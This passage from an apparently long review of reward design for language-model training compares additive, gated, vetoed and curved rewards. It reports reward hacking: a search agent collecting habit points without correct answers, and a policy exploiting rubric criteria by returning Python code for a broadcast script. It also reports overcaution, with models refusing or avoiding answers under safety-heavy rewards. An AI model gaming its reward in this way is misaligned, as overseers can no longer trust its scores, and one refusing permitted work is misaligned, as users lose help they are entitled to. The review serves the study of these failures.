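Their results better fit a different explanation, that the main fault was too little data. The ordinary reward, used alone, worked about as well as its average with the attribute scores, so the benefit seems to come from the features that the network learns, which help it to score unfamiliar answers. Similarly, when they started from a stronger network with 7 billion parameters, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts.

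The joint model needs attribute ratings, which are harder to collect than comparisons, but it scores an answer in a single pass. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models takes two passes. This combination did worse than the ordinary reward model alone at choosing among many answers, because the attribute model was weak.

### Points for good habits

The clearest case for a wrong formula comes from the search agent mentioned earlier. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how he trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for evidence. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

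- points for overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one
- points for using words from the passages it had found
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for badly formed search commands

At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302, with answers running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

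Verma blames the sum, because it paid for good habits whether or not the answer was right. He replaced it with

R = F + F · σ(F) · H

where F is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, H is the total for the four habits, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The factor F · σ(F) acts as a gate. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

Suppose good habits are worth 0.4 points. If the reward is a sum, a wrong answer with good habits earns 0.4 and a right one earns 1.4. With the gate, these answers earn 0 and 1.29. The interaction contrast between correctness and good habits is then 1.29 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.29, so the gate makes them complements.

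Verma argues that changing the weights could not have fixed the sum, because some mixture of habits would always earn points without a right answer. But under a sum, a right answer still earns its full points whatever the agent's habits, so collecting points for habits makes the agent less accurate only if it conflicts with answering correctly. The penalty on searches could create that conflict. By step 1,000 the agent was making only about one search per question, which is too few for questions that require two separate facts. A smaller penalty might have helped.

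Verma's later experiments also complicate his explanation:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | Collapsed, with many needless searches |
| Sum without a gate | Kept training, but did worse than with the gate |
| Gate with a fixed weight | Worst of these variants |

The run without a gate did not collapse, so something besides the sum must have contributed to the earlier failure. The run that rewarded only correctness did collapse, so removing the points for habits is not a solution. A gate can do more harm than a sum if it does not adjust to how correct the answer is.

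The gate has drawbacks too. If nearly all answers are wrong, it stays shut and the agent learns nothing about how to search. Verma recommends teaching such an agent by imitation first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions. The gate also cancels penalties when an answer is wrong, so a completely wrong answer after ten searches scores the same as one after a single search.

His evidence has gaps as well. He had planned to remove each habit from the reward in turn, but one of these experiments ran out of memory, he paused another, and a third had not started. His best agent averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and he has not found out why the scores differ. Earlier in the project he used only about 36 questions per dataset, which gives each dataset's score a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. If the fall from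 26.8% to 19.9% comes from tests of that size, some of it could be due to chance.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

The comparison by Lv and colleagues, in which only the formula changed, is better controlled. Their gains extend beyond the medical results. On average across medical, writing and legal benchmarks, reducing the credit for criteria with unmet prerequisites did better than a sum for both of the models they trained:

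| Formula used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit without the prerequisite | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit without the prerequisite | 72.6 | 73.9 |

When Lv and colleagues chose the prerequisites among criteria at random, the medical score was 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 from summing the criteria. So the method's success depends on which criteria are prerequisites, not just on making the reward less additive.

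They also tried keeping the sum and writing the prerequisites into the criteria. For example, a criterion about citing the patient's values might become one about citing them in support of a safe dose. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, while their own method reached 73.3. So more than half of the improvement didn't require changing the formula. The rest may come from asking the judge simpler questions, since the rewritten criteria require two things at once and judges often give credit for only one.

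One of these results is hard to explain by a wrong formula alone. HealthBench adds up points, so if the judge's verdicts were correct and training worked perfectly, a policy trained on the sum should get the highest score. Yet under HealthBench's official scoring, the policies trained on the sum averaged 55.2, and those trained with reduced credit averaged 61.5. Perhaps the prerequisites filter out some of the training judge's mistakes, or help the policy learn the basic criteria first. In either case, the new formula's higher score would not show that the sum misrepresents what people want.

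In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people also preferred the policy trained with reduced credit in 72.9% of the comparisons that were not ties. However, they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether a medical or legal expert would consider them correct.

The method requires someone to identify the prerequisites. Lv and colleagues used a language model for this, and people who checked 180 of its links accepted 91.7% of them. Lv and colleagues did not measure how many links the model had missed. In 300 cases labelled by people, the method cut undeserved credit by about 88% but kept only 65% of deserved credit, compared with 23% under the strict rule. The method also cannot represent substitutes, such as applying the bicarbonate formula and showing the calculation.

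A veto is a stricter way to stop points on one criterion from making up for a failure on another. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a rubric that changes during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the policy seems to be exploiting a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a ban. An answer that violates any ban gets a reward of zero.

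For example, a user asked for a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required "a script". The policy returned Python code. The judge then added a ban on programming scripts.

Li and colleagues compared the veto with a version that averaged the bans with the other criteria. The table gives results on Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult prompts, and InfoBench, which measures how well answers follow instructions:

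| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Bans averaged with other criteria | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Bans with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Bans with a veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 |

The veto did better than averaging on both benchmarks, which is evidence that letting other points make up for a violation does some harm. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each run produces its own bans. The full method also sharpens vague criteria when the judge finds no exploitation. On Arena-Hard, this helped more than the veto did, so the quality of the criteria seems to matter at least as much as the formula.

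Under a veto, one mistaken ban removes the whole reward, so the reference answers are important. With them, other strong language models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about exploitation, compared with only 65.3% without them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reserves part of its veto for faults that are easier to recognise, such as endless repetition or mixed languages.

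### Less hacking with the same sum

Randomly leaving out criteria during training, as in *Rubric Dropout*, reduces hacking without changing the formula. At each step, all answers to the same prompt are judged on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them every 20 steps on medical and science questions held out of training. Both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%.

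The table compares the largest model's results with and without dropout, averaged over steps 400 to 600. Wrong credit is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected:

| | Full rubric | About half left out |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine: wrong credit | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science: stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
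| Science: wrong credit | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Over many steps, each criterion keeps roughly the same share of the reward, so the policy still trains on essentially the same sum, with added noise. The noise is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by meeting one criterion worth 10 points, and another by meeting ten criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 5 points, but the first is always either 0 or 10, while the second is between 2 and 8 about 98% of the time. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a general improvement. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

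If a rubric repeats a requirement, leaving out one copy may change little. If each of three copies has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria as a group, which raised the largest model's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Both judges in this experiment add up the same criteria, so the gap between their scores measures misjudged credit. Dropout reduced hacking without changing the sum, so the sum alone does not determine how much hacking occurs. The experiment does not rule out harm from the sum, because an answer that exploited a missing attribute or a wrong formula could score well with both judges.

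Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, and it hardly changed the score on the full training rubric. But it only slows the decline. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. Leaving out too many criteria also does harm. With about 60% of them gone, the average medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the 28.2% with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

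## Does assumed independence explain failures to balance helpfulness and safety?

Assumed independence could explain some failures to balance helpfulness and safety, but the experiments so far point more clearly to a narrower fault, which is trading helpfulness against safety at a fixed rate. A model may give dangerous help because the reward for helping exceeds the penalty for the danger, or it may refuse so readily that it is of little use.

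Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. They argue that training on a weighted sum pushes a model towards either refusing the expert or complying unsafely. Their reasons are that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another, and that some compromises cannot be reached with any choice of weights.

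### Paying for harm with helpfulness

Suppose a judge scores answers for helpfulness and safety, each from 0 to 10. A dangerous answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and a safer answer scores 4 and 6. If the two scores count equally, the dangerous answer wins by 11 to 10.

Tripling the weight on safety makes the safer answer win by 22 to 15. Since helpfulness cannot rise above 10, no answer with a safety score of 2 can beat one with a safety score of 6. But the same weight applies to trivial risks. A model would cut its helpfulness from 8 to 6 to raise its safety from 9 to 10. A weight high enough to rule out serious violations therefore makes the model overcautious elsewhere.

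Both problems in this example arise because the sum is linear. If each point of safety counted for much more between 2 and 6 than between 9 and 10, the reward could avoid them and still be additive.

Interactions between the values would be a separate problem. For example, detailed instructions make an answer better if the request is harmless and worse if it is dangerous. A sum of helpfulness and safety scores can still rank such answers correctly if the safety score is lower for detailed attack instructions than for vague ones.

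Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting objectives, legitimate disagreement or missing information. By their standard, only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% if partial successes count. They did not compare models trained with different formulas, so the results don't show that a weighted sum caused the failures. Some failures must have another cause, because no way of combining scores can supply a missing fact, such as whether the person asking for the code has permission to test the system.

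### Compromises that no weights can reach

The second argument concerns whole policies. Suppose a developer can choose among three:

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with every request | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses every request | 0 | 1 |
| Gives cautious help | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither extreme policy beats the cautious one on both values, so all three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which any gain on one value requires a loss on another. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety. The extreme policies then score w and 1 − w, and the cautious one scores 0.4. For any w, at least one extreme policy scores 0.5 or more, so the cautious policy never scores highest.

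*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the choice of weights geometrically. The weights set the slope of a straight line, which slides outwards across a plot of the policies until it reaches the last one. If the frontier has a dent (a non-convex region), that last policy is never inside the dent.

Other formulas can select policies in the dent. Tchebycheff scalarisation judges a policy by the value on which it falls furthest short of the ideal. Each extreme policy in the table falls short by 1 on one value, while the cautious policy falls short by 0.6 on both, so the cautious policy scores best. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that balance several objectives, compared a few such formulas. A smoothed version of Tchebycheff's was the most reliable on highly non-convex frontiers.

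Mixing policies at random can remove the dent. A developer who tosses a coin for each request to choose between the two extreme policies gets an average of 0.5 on each value. This is higher than the cautious policy scores on either value, so the cautious policy is no longer on the frontier.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, prove a general version of this for language models. A weighted sum can recover the whole frontier if the model can represent every probability distribution over answers and training finds the best policy for each set of weights. They consider these conditions easy to satisfy. Language models choose their answers at random, so the first condition is a reasonable approximation, but nothing guarantees the second. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* stresses that the relation between a model's parameters and its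 average scores is highly non-linear. This could stop training from finding the best policy, but it does not create an inward dent in the frontier if the model can mix policies.

If helpfulness and safety have equal weights, every mixture of always refusing and always complying gets the same total score. With any other weights, one of those two policies scores highest, so a small change in the weights could switch the best policy from refusing everything to complying with everything. A KL penalty makes the change gradual. For example, suppose the starting policy is equally likely to comply or refuse, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. With a weight of 0.55 on helpfulness, the best policy complies about 73% of the time.

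A more basic objection is that hardly anyone wants a model that decides by coin toss whether to help with an attack. Someone who multiplies each answer's helpfulness by its safety values every cautious answer at 0.16 and every extreme answer at 0, and so prefers the cautious policy despite its lower averages. But this preference does not require an interaction either. Adding the square roots of the two scores also favors the cautious answer, at 1.26 against 1 for an extreme one. Once mixing is possible, the dent in the frontier is no longer evidence against additive rewards. The case against them then depends on how people value individual answers, which a curved sum like this one may describe well enough.

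### Bending each reward before adding

Two groups of researchers have tried curved sums. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count an answer as good on an attribute if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Their reward for helpfulness and harmlessness is

u = log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards, ref₁ and ref₂ are the rewards of the reference answers, and σ turns each gap into the probability that people prefer the new answer. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability that the answer is good on both attributes, if judgements of one are statistically independent of judgements of the other. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of that product.

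For example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each attribute, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards add up to about 4.4 for both answers, so a plain sum treats them as equal. But the first, more balanced answer has an 81% chance of being good on both attributes, and the second only 45%. Wang and colleagues calculate that training on the new reward multiplies the probability of the first answer relative to the second by 1.8.

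They tested the method on a small Google model, PaLM-2-XXS, using about 86,000 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. They used half of the data to fit the two reward models and the other half to train the policy, but they trained the combined policies only on the helpfulness prompts. For the plain sum, they tried nine weightings and kept the best. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's typical answer on both attributes.

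The transformed rewards won more often than the plain sum at every strength of KL penalty, and also when Wang and colleagues generated up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The advantage appeared even when the policy had moved little from its starting point and had little chance to hack the reward, so they credit it to requiring answers to be both helpful and safe. Each answer's helpfulness and safety scores were also closer together. However, the larger reward model learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones and may share their mistakes, and a measure that requires success on both attributes favours a reward designed to produce it.

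The transformed reward represents a logical "and", but training on it involves no interaction between attributes. Training maximises the average of the logarithm, which is a sum of one function per attribute, so its interaction contrast is always zero. The transformation does change how much reward an improvement adds, depending on how high the attribute already scores. In the unbalanced answer, a small improvement on the weak attribute adds 55 times as much reward as an equal improvement on the strong one.

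Adding curved functions of the attribute scores can also limit how much a high score on one attribute makes up for a low score on another. If the functions are logarithms of probabilities, for example, each attribute contributes at most zero. An answer with a 1% chance of being good on safety then scores at most −4.6, however helpful it is, while an answer with a 50% chance of being good on both helpfulness and safety scores −1.4.

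Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value goods. One condition is that a person gains less from each extra piece of bread, and another is that bread is enormously valuable to someone who has none. Maura-Rivero and colleagues left the helpfulness reward alone and replaced the harmlessness reward r with

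- log(r + 1) if r is above 0
- 2r if r is 0 or below

Raising harmlessness from −2 to −1 therefore adds 2 points, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.4. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness reward of 3 and a harmlessness reward of −2, and another has a helpfulness reward of 1 and a harmlessness reward of 0. A plain sum gives both answers 1, while the new reward gives the first −1 and the second 1.

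They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on each reward, and a larger language model compared their answers. Excluding ties, the model trained on the curved reward won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the comparisons on harmlessness, so it won about a third of all the comparisons on harmlessness and lost about a ninth.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also report what happened when they used only half of the curve:

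| Change to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 75% | 52% |
| Only the logarithm above 0 | 88% | 7% |
| Only the doubled penalty below 0 | 65% | 60% |

With only the logarithm, the model avoided answering, and 82% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Most of the improvement came from the doubled penalty, which acts like a higher weight on safety that applies only to harmful answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their reward only with an equally weighted sum, so a plain sum with more weight on safety might have achieved some of the same improvement.

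Less reward hacking could also explain some of it. The model trained on the plain sum answered a question about food and culture with pleasantries, a smiley and a disclaimer about medical advice.

Both experiments are evidence against constant exchange rates but not against separability, because both rewards are still sums with one term per attribute. A test of whether helpfulness and safety interact would have to compare a sum of nonlinear terms with a formula in which how much one adds to the reward depends on the other.

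### A sum against a product

The closest experiment to that test is in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, where Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They simply added the two rewards in one run and multiplied them in another.

The sum and the product gave almost identical results. On a set of general instructions, the sum led to scores of 3.03 for usefulness and 3.49 for harmlessness, and the product led to 3.02 and 3.48. On two other datasets, no score differed by more than 0.01. If using a plain sum were the main reason for a poor balance, multiplying should have made a visible difference.

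A product of two rewards can behave much like a sum, though, if the rewards vary little. When they are near 3 and 4, raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.40 to the product and raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.30. Raising both adds 0.71, so the interaction contributes only 0.01. General instructions also rarely require a choice between helping and avoiding harm. A test on dangerous requests, with rewards that ranged from very low to very high, would be more informative.

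On other tasks, the choice mattered more, but no option was consistently better. For science questions, where the rewards covered correctness and format, multiplying them raised one small model's overall score from 41.4 to 44.4 and lowered another's from 63.2 to 54.3.

Liang and colleagues' method improved on both formulas. It trains one policy for each reward and combines the policies when the model writes an answer. On the general instructions, it scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness. Since both scores rose, the sum and the product had mainly trained the model less well on both values, rather than forcing it to choose between them. The method does include an interaction between the rewards, because it also steers the model away from answers that fail on any one of them. Liang and colleagues tested removing that part only on tasks that use software tools, where accuracy by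 one measure fell from 36.2% to 34.8%.

### When training neglects one value

Training can also fail to improve a value that the reward includes. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small training step improves an attribute if its score has a positive covariance with the total reward, meaning that the model's answers with higher total reward also tend to score higher on that attribute. If the covariance is negative, the attribute gets worse.

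Suppose that, among a model's current answers, helpfulness has a variance of 0.09, safety has a variance of 0.01, and the covariance between them is −0.02. With a weight of ½ on each, the covariance between safety and the total is

½ × 0.01 + ½ × (−0.02) = −0.005

The next step of training therefore lowers safety, even though the reward includes it. Safety would start to improve only if it had more than two thirds of the weight. This example involves no interaction between the two values. If people valued helpfulness and safety equally and additively, the gain in helpfulness would outweigh the loss of safety, so a falling safety score doesn't by itself show that the formula is wrong.

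Lu and Jiang tested whether the method of combining rewards matters by comparing nine existing methods, including Tchebycheff's, and one of their own. In the main experiment, they trained three small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, clearly and concisely. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. No other objective fell this way. Eighteen of the 19 runs used the two older models. On the newest model, only the plain weighted sum had the problem.

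The effect is real, because one of the older models reached an accuracy of 0.54 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.36 when trained on the sum of all three objectives. But it depends at least as much on the model as on the formula. The covariance rule does not explain all of it, because accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was rarely negative.

Lu and Jiang's own method keeps the weighted sum and raises an attribute's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. With the highest target, accuracy ended at 0.44 instead of 0.36, though answers were somewhat less concise. Changing the weights during training can therefore make the model less likely to neglect an attribute, without letting the attributes interact. However, mathematics answers are only a rough guide to helpfulness and safety, because a wordy solution is not dangerous.

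### Putting safety first

Some people would say that no amount of helpfulness could justify a catastrophe. Bao and colleagues argue that some conflicts are "vertical vetoes", in which safety or the law overrides helpfulness instead of being weighed against it. Vetoes in rubric rewards apply a similar idea to individual answers.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what strict priority means for gambles. They start from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and add another, Safety First, which describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

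Safety First conflicts with the axiom of continuity. Suppose a useful answer is better than a dull one, and a dull one is better than a catastrophe. Continuity requires some gamble between the useful answer and the catastrophe to be exactly as good as the dull answer. Under Safety First no such gamble exists, because a gamble with any chance of catastrophe is worse than the dull answer, and one with no chance is better.

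Without continuity, one number is not enough to represent the preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if an agent compares them in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, and compares the average value of the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal.

Strict priority for safety is compatible with separability. A person who always puts safety first, and who prefers more helpfulness at any given level of safety, treats both attributes as preferentially independent. Shakerinava and colleagues' version of strict priority includes an interaction only because it treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so helpfulness adds no value when the outcome is unsafe.

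Giving safety strict priority is attractive because the agent can't accept more risk in exchange for more usefulness. In one example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe area. If it is only penalised for each step in the area, it may still cut across to save time, whereas an agent that puts safety first goes round. Another common approach is to maximise usefulness while keeping risk below a limit, but if the limit is above zero, that agent may cut across as well. The best policy under such a limit may also have to choose actions at random or depend on where the agent starts. Under mild assumptions, strict priority allows a single policy without randomness to be best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using strict priority to keep an AI system inside a sandbox.

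The case against giving safety strict priority is that real risks are almost never exactly equal, so helpfulness would almost never count. If one policy has a 1.000 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and another has 1.001 in a million, strict priority picks the first, even if the first is useless and the second cures diseases. A model that refused every request might well rank highest. The ranking would also depend on tiny errors in the risk estimates. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody should trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

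A large enough penalty on risk often leads to the same choice as giving safety strict priority. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and the safest policy's risk is lower than any other's by at least 0.001. If more than 1,000 times the risk is subtracted from helpfulness, the safest policy always scores highest. A large enough penalty exists unless differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, which is also when strict priority is hardest to defend.

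### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward is enough to explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives but said one number can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who disagree, recall Sutton saying in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

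Vamplew and colleagues object that there may be no weights that lead to the best compromise, and that suitable weights can be hard to find even when they exist. Both objections are about weighted sums, but a single number can also represent values that interact, as in the health-and-wealth example. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a single utility function is enough to represent the preferences of anyone who satisfies the axioms. Bao and colleagues say that scalar rewards assume values are linear and can compensate for one another, which is true of weighted sums but not of every scalar reward.

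OpenAI has used a scalar reward in which helpfulness and safety interact as complements. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that is high only if an answer is both helpful and safe. Truly unsafe content earns zero, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful refusal earns little. The helpfulness score also gives credit for safe alternatives, so a model that cannot answer a dangerous question directly can still earn a high reward.

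Vamplew and colleagues note that a non-linear formula could solve the problem of unreachable compromises but has drawbacks. Suppose an agent should do a job as well as possible while keeping its safety score above a threshold. The score may cross the threshold and later fall below it, so the agent gets no reward until the task is over, which makes long tasks harder to learn. This delay matters much less for a chatbot, because developers usually score its complete answers anyway.

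They also point out that people's priorities change, and that an agent trained on a single reward must then learn again. They prefer agents that learn about each objective separately and then apply a utility function to the results. Such an agent still combines the objectives into one number when it makes a choice, so part of the disagreement is about when to combine them rather than whether to.

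Keeping the objectives separate for longer can help show whether a model stayed safe by being useless or became useful by breaking a rule, which Bao and colleagues note a single score cannot do. Separation can also make a model easier to adjust. Liang and colleagues trained separate policies for correctness, format and length of reasoning, then gave one policy at a time a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each objective did best when its own policy had the highest weight, and changing the weights required no further training.
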